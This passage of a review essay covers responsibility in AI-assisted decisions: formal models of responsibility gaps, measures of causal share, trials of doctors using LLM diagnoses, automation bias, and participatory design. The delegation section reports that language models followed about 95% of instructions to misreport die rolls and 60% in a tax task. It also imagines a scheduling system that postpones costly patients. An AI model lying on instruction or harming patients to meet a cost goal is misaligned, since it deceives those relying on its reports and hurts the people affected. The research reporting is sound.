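However, extra reviewers can reduce the credit each one receives. If one objection is enough and all three object, each has a degree of 1/3 for stopping the treatment, because the other two would have had to approve for the third's objection to matter. Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers use this effect to measure how well a system tolerates faults, since a system is safer if its success does not depend heavily on any single component.

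They also define an agent's degree of blame as the average of her degrees of responsibility in the situations she considered possible before she acted, weighted by the probability of each. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

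Suppose the doctor in the breast cancer case thought there was a 5% chance that surgery would seriously harm his patient. His degree of blame would be 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If he should have known the chance was 40%, his degree of blame by that standard would be 0.4. The formula cannot determine which figure to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. They leave it to lawyers to argue about what he should have known.

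### Elected dictatorships

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, proved that for a large class of yes-or-no decisions in which agents know all earlier moves, a process has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. A process is an elected dictatorship if every possible course of events includes a point at which somebody is a dictator, meaning that she can force a yes from there and can also force a no, whatever the others do. The dictator need not be the same person each time, and nobody has to hold an actual election. A hospital using such a process therefore cannot ensure that somebody is always responsible without giving someone this power at some point.

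One of their examples is a dean who can decide a question herself or pass it to a three-person committee that votes by secret ballot. No member can guarantee either result. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because she could have decided otherwise herself. Hospital managers who delegate a decision to a committee would be in the same position.

Half of the proof is easy. If somebody was a dictator at some point, she could have forced the opposite of what happened, so she is responsible for it. The other half works by contradiction:

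1. Suppose a process has no gap, but one course of events never makes anybody a dictator.
2. Somebody is responsible for how it ends, so at some point somebody could force one of the two outcomes. Take the earliest such point, and say that agent A could force a yes there. A could not also force a no, or A would be a dictator.
3. Events can continue from there so that A always keeps the power to force a yes and never gains the power to force a no. They then end in a yes.
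4. While A can force a yes, no other agent can force a no. Otherwise both could carry out their strategies, and the process would have to end both ways.
5. Nobody could therefore have prevented this yes from that point on. As there is no gap, somebody must have been able to prevent it earlier. But nobody could force anything earlier, which is a contradiction.

The theorem covers both outcomes, so letting any reviewer stop a treatment does not satisfy it. If the treatment goes ahead, everyone who could have objected is responsible. But if the reviewers stop a treatment that the patient needed, there is a gap, because no single reviewer could have guaranteed that the treatment would go ahead. Naumov and Tao find the same pattern in the rules for launching American nuclear missiles, which require the president to give an order and two officers to turn keys together. All three are responsible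 for a launch, but nobody is counterfactually responsible if the president fails to order one.

The result also depends on there being only two outcomes. Suppose a doctor shortlists two of three cancer treatments and the patient chooses between them. The doctor could have prevented the chosen treatment by leaving it off the list, so there is never a gap. Yet neither can ever force whichever of the three treatments they want, so there is no dictator.

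*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), also by Naumov and Tao, proves a related result for decision processes in which agents move one at a time and know all earlier moves. Any such process that never makes two agents responsible for the same outcome must also be an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. In a secret majority vote, no voter can guarantee any outcome. The vote therefore avoids both diffusion and dictatorship, but it leaves a responsibility gap.

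### When agents do not know enough

The doctor decides whether to operate after seeing the ranking, so he is a dictator and there is no responsibility gap over that decision. His excuse was that he did not know which choice would harm the patient. Naumov and Tao consider a simpler, similar case, in which Alice holds two straws and Bob draws one. One straw would give him the result he wants, but he cannot tell which. They therefore count an agent as responsible only if she also knew how to prevent the outcome. By this standard, the doctor may be responsible for the operation but not for the injury.

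Under this stricter definition, gap-free processes no longer match elected dictatorships exactly. A process still has no gap if every course of events includes somebody who knows how to force each outcome. But a process can also be gap-free if somebody knows how to force one outcome and has a move that would force the other, even if she cannot identify that move. Every course of events in a gap-free process must include at least such a half-informed dictator, but including one does not always prevent a gap. This supports Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that having the final word is not enough without knowledge.

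### The order of decisions

A hospital could sometimes close a responsibility gap by having people decide in turn. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine three dancers, Ann, Bob and Charles, who must present a woman and a man in matching costumes. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible when they fail. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If she chooses last, she can match one of the men, so she alone is responsible.

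Changing the order in which people decide does not always close the gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board wrongly refuses, it is not counterfactually responsible for the execution, because the governor might have refused anyway. The governor is not responsible either, because he cannot overrule the board. The same gap arises if the governor decides first. A hospital that required two signatures for an urgent operation would also have this gap whenever the first doctor wrongly refused to sign.

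This result is uncomfortable because the board's refusal made the execution certain, and many people would probably blame the board for that. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that another concept of responsibility, "seeing to it", would cover the board.

Checking a complicated rule for gaps can also be very hard. Twenty people with two options each can produce more than a million combinations of choices. Ruling out a gap means showing that, for every harmful combination, some agent had a move that would have prevented the harm no matter how others responded later. Jiang and Naumov proved that this problem is "Π3-complete" when the rule is written as a compact formula. Ruling out diffusion is "Π2-complete", and so, surprisingly, is ruling out both together. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for these problems, so a hospital would do better to choose a simple rule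 than to check a complicated one.

### Shared responsibility as a safety net

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as a goal. A process has "peer k-oversight" if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With k = 2, if one agent makes a mistake or acts maliciously, another can still prevent the harm.

Formal models show how dividing control can create a responsibility gap. In one example, there are three factories and three lakes, and each factory must dump its waste into one of the two lakes it can reach. The fish in a lake die if two factories choose it. The factories choose in turn, and sometimes the first two choices leave the third factory with only polluted lakes to choose from. None of the three could have guaranteed that the fish would survive. If one company controls the second and third factories,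 it can always keep the fish alive, and the gap disappears.

Mohsen and Naumov's main theorem is that if any division of control over a process achieves k-oversight, some division among only k agents achieves it too. A hospital that wants two people responsible for every harmful operation therefore never needs to divide control among more than two. If it gives two doctors the power to stop an operation, a third reviewer without that power doesn't strengthen the guarantee, although she may notice something the others miss. Mohsen and Naumov also give a fast method for finding a suitable division, but it requires a complete map of the process, which may be enormous.

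This theorem covers only harmful outcomes, so it does not require a dictator. Giving each of several doctors a veto can ensure that they are all responsible if a harmful operation goes ahead, but leave a responsibility gap if they wrongly prevent a useful one.

### The user's causal share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used information theory to measure how much a doctor's judgement adds to a recommendation, which none of the preceding models measures. Designers need an average over many future cases, so Douer and Meyer did not use the 1/(k + 1) formula, which applies to one known set of past actions.

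Let Y be the software's classification of a case, X the person's choice and Z the action that follows. If the person has the final word, Z is the same as X, and the formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X) is the sum of −p(x) log₂ p(x) over the person's possible choices x, each with probability p(x). It is 0 if she always makes the same choice and 1 if she chooses each of two options equally often. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about her choice once the software's output is known, and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about her choice and the output together. The result, H(X | Y)/H(X), is the proportion of the uncertainty about her choice that the software's output does not explain.

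Suppose software recommends surgery for half of a doctor's patients and radiotherapy for the other half, and he follows it 90% of the time in each group. Then H(X) = 1, H(Y) = 1 and H(X, Y) ≈ 1.47, so his share of the responsibility is about 47%. If he followed it 99% of the time, his share would be about 8%.

The formula measures how closely a person's choices depend on the software, not how well the person makes them. A doctor who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. Like the SCHUFA test, the formula treats careful and unthinking agreement alike, and gives both a share of 0%.

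In Douer and Meyer's model, a rational person's share of responsibility falls as the software becomes more accurate and rises as the person becomes more accurate. If time is ignored and the person can choose either way, her share is the same whether she must approve an action or can only veto it, so Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch has no effect.

### Calculated and felt responsibility

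Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared these calculations with the behaviour of 90 students in two experiments. The students acted as quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. Software gave them a red or green signal. The researchers made the task easier for some students than for others and varied the software. They then calculated each group's ideal share of responsibility, measured its actual share and asked the students how much they had relied on the software.

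| Experiment | Student's own accuracy | Software | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Low | Accurate, with a suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Low | Accurate, but set to raise many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

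Across the six conditions, the average measured share correlated at 0.98 with the calculated share and at 0.94 with the students' ratings, so the students had a good sense of when they were contributing more. Despite these high correlations, students with low accuracy took on far more than the ideal share when they used accurate software, because they overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, they would have done better by following the signals, which shows that a larger causal share can go with worse decisions.

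The ratings in the table measured how much the students felt they contributed, not how open to blame they felt. The students also rated how far they agreed that another person using the software "remains responsible" for the task. Average agreement was lower for the software that left people a smaller share, but it never fell below 4, the middle of the scale, even where the calculated share was only 12%. The participants were mostly engineering students doing a simple task in which nobody could get hurt, so doctors and patients might answer differently.

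### An illustration: voting on an alarm threshold

This invented case shows how the models could apply to participatory design. The hospital adds an alarm that warns doctors when surgery may be too dangerous for a patient's heart. A design group of five can choose a sensitive setting, which gives many false alarms, or a strict one, which gives few but misses some patients. The group chooses the strict setting 5–0 in a secret majority vote. The alarm later stays silent for a woman with a weak heart, and her doctor operates and harms her. He would not have operated if the alarm had sounded.

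No member of the group could have guaranteed a different result, so none is counterfactually responsible. Three of them would have had to vote the other way to change the result, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. The doctor has a degree of 1 because he could have declined to operate, even though he may have known least about the alarm. A hospital that relied on these numbers alone could turn him into a moral crumple zone.

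The degree of blame partly corrects this. If the doctor reasonably thought that a silent alarm left a 2% risk of such an injury, his degree of blame is 0.02. If a member of the group had seen test results showing a 30% risk for patients like this one, and expected the vote to be unanimous and the doctor to trust the alarm, her degree of blame is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, five times as high as his.

A different voting rule would change who in the group is counterfactually responsible.

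| Rule | If the strict setting leads to harm | If the sensitive setting leads to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Secret majority vote | Nobody | Nobody |
| Any member can block the strict setting | All five | Nobody |
| The chair has the final word | The chair | The chair |

The sensitive setting could cause harm if doctors got so many false alarms that they began to ignore them. It could also increase the doctors' causal share. In Douer and Meyer's second experiment, the oversensitive software flagged 65% of the sound products, so a red signal meant little and students had to rely more on their own judgement. By choosing the sensitive setting, the design group could similarly shift the work of judging patients onto doctors who had no vote. The formula would not give the group any share for this, because it treats the software's settings as fixed.

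### Causal share and moral responsibility

The models assume much of what philosophers dispute. The logicians quote Frankfurt for the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, but Frankfurt stated it in order to argue against it, as Mohsen and Naumov mention in a footnote. The models also count a move as available whatever the consequences for the agent, so a doctor counts as able to object even if her manager would dismiss her for it. Chockler and Halpern say that they deliberately left intentions and the agent's alternatives out of their definitions, both of which matter to moral judgement.

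Naumov and Tao consider it generally undesirable for several people to be responsible because it can create a "circle of blame", whereas Mohsen and Naumov recommend it as protection against mistakes. The mathematics also can't determine which view is right, because that depends on whether people who share a veto use it or leave it to one another.

A measure of causal share is most useful as a warning before anyone is harmed. If a hospital makes doctors answer for every decision but their expected share is only 12%, it should ask whether they have enough information and time to contribute more. The figure is an average, so it cannot show what a doctor contributed to one patient's treatment. A low share does not excuse a doctor either, because one who approves every recommendation without reading the patient's notes has a share of zero and may deserve blame for contributing nothing.

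## Whether assigning responsibility changes how people decide

Baum and colleagues expect a manager who faces blame to decide more carefully, and Kiener expects much the same of people who must answer for harm. Researchers can test this by telling some people that they are responsible, telling others something different, and comparing their decisions. Most of the relevant experiments measure how people decide with AI, or whom people blame afterwards, without changing who is responsible.

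### A trial with 96 doctors

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a more direct test, an online trial with licensed hospital doctors. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, the doctor gave a first diagnosis, rated their confidence in it, and then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. Doctors could change their diagnosis and rate their confidence again only if the two diagnoses differed.

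Liu and Wu randomly divided 105 doctors among four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. They told one group that doctors were fully responsible for the diagnosis and another that doctors and the AI's developers were equally responsible. In a "dynamic" group, a cue about responsibility appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group received none of these instructions or cues.

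| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | P value | Calibration score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | | | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.004 (−0.089 to 0.098) | .93 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to 0.007) | .07 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) | .004 | 0.040 |

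The dynamic group got about one more case in ten right than the control group. If the arrangement had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large (the P value) would be .004, which is low enough to remain significant after a strict correction for the six possible comparisons between groups. The equal group got about one fewer case in ten right, but that difference was not significant at the usual .05 threshold. Full responsibility made no measurable difference, but with only 24 doctors in a group, the trial cannot rule out a gain or loss of nearly one case in ten.

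The groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the differences arose after the doctors saw the AI's advice. Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than the others did, with no significant difference between these two groups. The dynamic group therefore seems to have done better because its doctors chose more wisely when to change.

### The calibration scores

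Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Liu and Wu define it as the absolute difference between confidence (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and accuracy (1 for a correct diagnosis, 0 for a wrong one). The dynamic group's score of 0.040 is hard to reconcile with this definition if the difference is calculated separately for each case.

Suppose a doctor gets seven cases out of ten right and always rates her confidence at 5 on the seven-point scale, which rescales to 0.67. The difference is 0.33 for each correct diagnosis and 0.67 for each wrong one, so her average is (7 × 0.33 + 3 × 0.67) / 10, or about 0.43. To average 0.040, doctors would need almost complete confidence in their correct diagnoses and almost none in their wrong ones, even though they had chosen to submit both.

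The score makes more sense if Liu and Wu compared each doctor's average confidence with her overall accuracy. The same doctor would then score 0.70 − 0.67 = 0.03. On that reading, doctors in the dynamic group were about as confident overall as their accuracy warranted, but may not have known which of their diagnoses were wrong. The equal group's score of 0.383 suggests serious overconfidence, because its doctors were right only about half the time.

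### Why the cue may have worked

Liu and Wu suggest that equal responsibility may have led doctors to leave some of the thinking to the AI. They did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, so this is a guess. The doctors' other answers weaken this explanation, because both the equal and the dynamic groups gave themselves less of the credit than the other groups did. If sharing credit with a machine were enough to make doctors careless, the dynamic group should have done worse too.

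The successful arrangement also changed both how responsibility was assigned and when the cue appeared, so a message reading "check this again", with no mention of responsibility, might have worked just as well. The timing is not entirely clear, because Liu and Wu also describe prompts for every group during each case.

Another trial makes this plausible. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors with AI training who diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating based on the judgement of three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations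 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The added information was about how reliable the advice was, not who would be responsible for a mistake.

How responsible people feel may also have little to do with how well they decide. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies while an AI system offered them six, four, two or one of six possible actions. Those with one option felt less responsible for a crash but made better decisions than everyone else, because the system left them the correct action in every round but the last. People with two options did not differ significantly from those with six in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. The advantage of having one option depends on the AI system being nearly always right. If it had left only a bad option, people would have needed the freedom to refuse it.

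### Whether reviewers catch errors

A hospital that relies on a human in the loop needs reviewers who notice when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

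| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a working product, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in hospitals.

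Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to use ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. Doctors who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the average loss there was about 28 points.

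This trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

People may not notice this happening to them. Only four of the 65 radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* agreed that they looked less carefully at a scan once the AI had marked it negative. The survey did not measure their behaviour, so their answers may be accurate, but a hospital should not rely on such self-reports.

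How reviewers are shown the AI's output may matter more. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement was most needed. The AI had answered 76 of them wrongly. Seeing the AI's top answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it had got wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

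That is a reason to ask a doctor for her own opinion before she sees the ranking, but it may not be enough. All the doctors in Liu and Wu's trial gave a first diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and the equal group still did poorly. These studies show that a reviewer can easily fail to catch errors. They did not vary who was responsible for catching them, so they don't show whether the threat of blame would make her fail less often.

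### Delegation and honesty

People might also behave worse when a machine acts on their behalf. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn four cents more by reporting a two as a six. In one experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways.

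| How people reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people find it morally harder to ask for a lie explicitly. Someone who writes "if the roll is two, report six" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The results fit this explanation, but participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions did not clearly support it.

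People did not always ask for more cheating when they delegated to a machine instead of a person. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans. In another experiment, on declaring income for tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

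Human and AI agents differed much more. People told to cheat as much as possible obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though obeying would have earned them money. Four language models obeyed about 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax experiment. The best way to prevent this was to end the user's instructions by explicitly forbidding the particular lie. General reminders about honesty often failed. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced, so the exact rates are out of date.

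The stakes were also small, since participants could earn at most 60 cents from the die game. But the results suggest a danger that people would miss if they blamed the last person in the chain. Suppose hospital managers told a scheduling system to "minimise costs" and it kept postponing patients who were expensive to treat. The managers would never have had to ask staff to do this, and nobody would have had the chance to refuse. If the managers had to write down which patients could wait and why, they might hesitate, and an inquiry could trace the decision to them.

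Köbis and colleagues did not test whether telling people that they would answer for the machine's reports made them more honest.

### Whom jurors and the public blame

Early research mostly examined whether people blame machines at all. For *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) surveyed two groups of about 200 Americans about bail decisions. One group judged human and AI advisers, and the other judged human and AI decision-makers. People blamed humans and AI to a similar degree, but gave humans more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task. They also expected both to justify themselves. Because the first group rated only the adviser and not the judge who followed the advice, the survey could not show whether blaming a machine takes blame away from a person.

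Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied whom people blame when an AI system cannot be held at fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI and to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that ran the system and the system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

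One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company, 45% to the user and none to the AI. If the company had absorbed the AI's share, it would have ended up with 55%. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or user. Scaling up everyone's share in proportion could produce this result, but in 26 of 95 answers, the victim or the user gained more than that would explain.

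No group in the experiment divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so some of the changes may be random. None of the cases involved a doctor who approves a recommendation. Still, the results give some support to Elish's worry that blame moves from the technology to a nearby person, and suggest that this person may even be the victim.

Following a machine's advice does not seem to excuse people more than following a human's. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let 633 Americans spend up to 20 points to punish people who had kept money for themselves instead of sharing it with a charity. Participants spent an average of 5.41 points when the selfish person had received no advice, 4.35 when a human had advised selfishness and 4.33 when an AI had. They punished people who had ignored advice to share more harshly.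 Participants considered the selfish person more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but did not punish that person more. The result may not apply to a doctor's honest mistake, because selfishness is a deliberate choice.

### When a doctor disagrees with AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, when the abnormality was bleeding in the brain, just over 56% sided with the patient if no AI was involved. Half did if the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did if the AI had found it. When both had missed it, the share was only a third among participants who knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

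These judgements also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a later experiment by the same group, a radiologist again overruled an AI system that had correctly detected bleeding. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so if he had also read it beforehand, even though he made the same mistake. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

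In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after her doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy dose. They included doctors because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated how reasonable her doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

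| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

American adults and German doctors judged the same unusual dose significantly more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. German adults made no clear distinction. The American results closely match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which tested 2,000 adults with the same story. But both studies used only one story, and Tacconelli and colleagues excluded more than 40% of their participants for reasons such as failed attention checks. The German doctors worked at university hospitals and may have less experience of lawsuits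 than real court experts.

Together, the experiments suggest that doctors have a legal reason to follow AI even when their own judgement differs. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this could lead to unnecessary tests and follow-up care. The jurors judged only cases in which harm had occurred, and in the radiology cases the AI was right whenever it and the radiologist disagreed. They therefore never saw a case in which a doctor had protected a patient by overruling a bad recommendation.

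It is less clear how much this affects doctors' actual decisions. In the survey of 65 radiologists, 21 worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. But *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, found that radiologists who had been wary of disagreeing with the software soon became comfortable doing so.

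### Which proposals gain support

There is little evidence that a hospital can improve decisions just by telling doctors they are fully responsible. Assigning full responsibility made no measurable difference in Liu and Wu's trial. The threat of a lawsuit is more frightening than a statement on a screen, so it could still make doctors more careful, but it could also make them follow a recommendation they doubt.

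The trial gives more support to Baum and colleagues' view that a reviewer most needs help when she and the system disagree, since the dynamic group did best with a cue at that moment. It did not test their main claim, that reviewers need the system's reasons, because every group saw GPT-5.2's reasons. In the breast cancer case, the doctor and the system disagreed at first, so such a cue might have led him to ask whether the system had taken the patient's weak heart into account. But the cue would not appear if a doctor and the system made the same mistake.

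The hospital could also have its doctors record their own choice of treatment before they see the ranking. This would give the patient a clearer account of how her doctor decided and might protect a doctor who departed from the ranking. But doctors might make a hasty first entry just to have one on record. The record might not show this, just as mock jurors who read that a radiologist had looked twice could not tell how carefully he had looked.

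The evidence for meaningful human control is indirect. The delegation experiments support requiring managers to state their instructions explicitly, which would also make a system's results easier to trace to those managers. But none of the experiments measured whether managers or developers find more faults in a system when they have a duty to test it, a duty that could have prevented the injury in the hospital case.

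The equal group's results are a reason not to tell doctors in advance that they share responsibility equally with the developers. They provide little evidence for or against Lang and colleagues' proposal that people accept responsibility voluntarily. Testing that proposal would require following doctors and developers after they had apologised for an error, to see whether they became more careful.

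Smith and colleagues' proposal to divide responsibility by foresight is also untested. Researchers could tell doctors and developers which errors each group would answer for, then count how many of those errors each group caught. The mock jurors' treatment of victims and users is a reason to agree on such a division before anyone is hurt, because people who assign blame afterwards may rule out the machine and then put too much blame on whoever is left.

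## What participatory design projects have achieved

Telling doctors that they are responsible does not reliably change how they decide. Supporters of participatory design expect involving doctors earlier to work better, because people who help design a system should come to understand it, gain some control over it and be willing to answer for its results. Enough projects now exist to show how often people get to help design these systems, but researchers have seldom checked whether helping makes them more responsible.

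### Who takes part, and in which decisions

Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, searched 4,318 records and found 37 studies in which clinical staff helped develop, pilot or evaluate such a system. Researchers in only eight of these studies described their work as co-design, co-creation or participatory design. In many of the others, researchers mainly interviewed clinicians or watched them try a prototype.

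Doctors took part in nearly all the projects, nurses in many, and therapists, pharmacists and patients in only a few. Rambach and colleagues think the shortage of nurses in these projects affects what a system can detect. Nurses see small changes in a patient's behaviour that may never reach the electronic record in a usable form, and developers who work only with doctors may not learn that this information is missing.

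Participants most often influenced the screens and explanations. In six studies they helped identify which variables the model should use, but developers usually chose the model itself. This resembles what Delgado and colleagues found in the 80 research papers they reviewed.

Participatory design projects have seldom discussed responsibility. Rambach and colleagues found explicit reflection on people's roles, clinicians' responsibility or the limits of AI support in nine of the 37 studies. In one other project, about planning care after a hospital stay, clinicians mainly discussed responsibility for forwarding documents and for recording who had submitted which data. In other projects, developers addressed responsibility indirectly, for example by letting users reject a suggestion. This lets doctors act when they disagree with a suggestion, but it does not settle who is responsible for the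 result if they do not reject it.

These counts may be too low, because researchers often described the participation only briefly and may have left such discussions out. More seriously, none of the 37 studies provided systematic evidence from routine care, so they cannot show whether doctors who helped design a system treated patients any differently.

The 131 projects in Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* are more encouraging. They come from public services, civic life and humanitarian work. The table shows how many documented participation at each stage, and one project can count at several stages.

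| Stage | Projects | Share of all 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Communities led 39 of these projects, and only six were public consultations. These results differ from Delgado and colleagues' partly because Mushkani left out projects that only tested a product with users. The collection also does not include every project, and half of its records come from North America and Europe, where projects are easier to find online. It shows that people can influence a system's purpose, but not how often they do.

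In the breast cancer case, doctors who helped define the problem could have asked whether software should rank treatments at all. But they would probably have needed to take part in data collection or evaluation to discover how few patients with weak hearts were in the records.

### Companies and public agencies

Companies involve people in AI development for different reasons than official guidance gives. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) examined 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, 26 of which recommended participation as a way to share power over decisions. Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who develop AI and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 58% involved people to understand their needs, but only 11% wanted to give agency to the people their system affected.

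The survey also found a large gap between the people a system affects and the people its developers involve. While 28% of respondents said that their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said that it affected people who were not users, but only 11% had involved them. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which come after most of the important choices. None of the ten interviewees described choosing a system's objectives with its users or other affected people.

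One interviewee had brought in experts "to give us their professional OK" because the company did not want to break the law. If the experts saw only a finished product, the company could use their approval to shield itself from blame, as critics of consultation describe.

The percentages are rough because Kallina and colleagues recruited about three-quarters of their respondents through an online research platform. But Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *Going public*, after interviewing nine people at companies developing AI and three outside experts. They concluded that participation in these companies was piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide.

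Public agencies can fail in a similar way, even without a profit motive. Allegheny County held six community meetings about its child-maltreatment scoring tool. In 2019, researchers who worked with affected families recorded the families' concerns. Pandey and Saxena found no mention of these concerns in the county's official documents, even as suggestions that officials had considered and rejected. Parents could not learn from those documents who had decided against the families' wishes, or why.

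### Models that vote on food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave participants far more influence in *WeBuildAI*. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers carry donated food to charities. Somebody has to choose a charity for each donation, and fairness often conflicts with efficiency. Choosing the nearest charity saves the volunteer a long drive, but another may need the food more.

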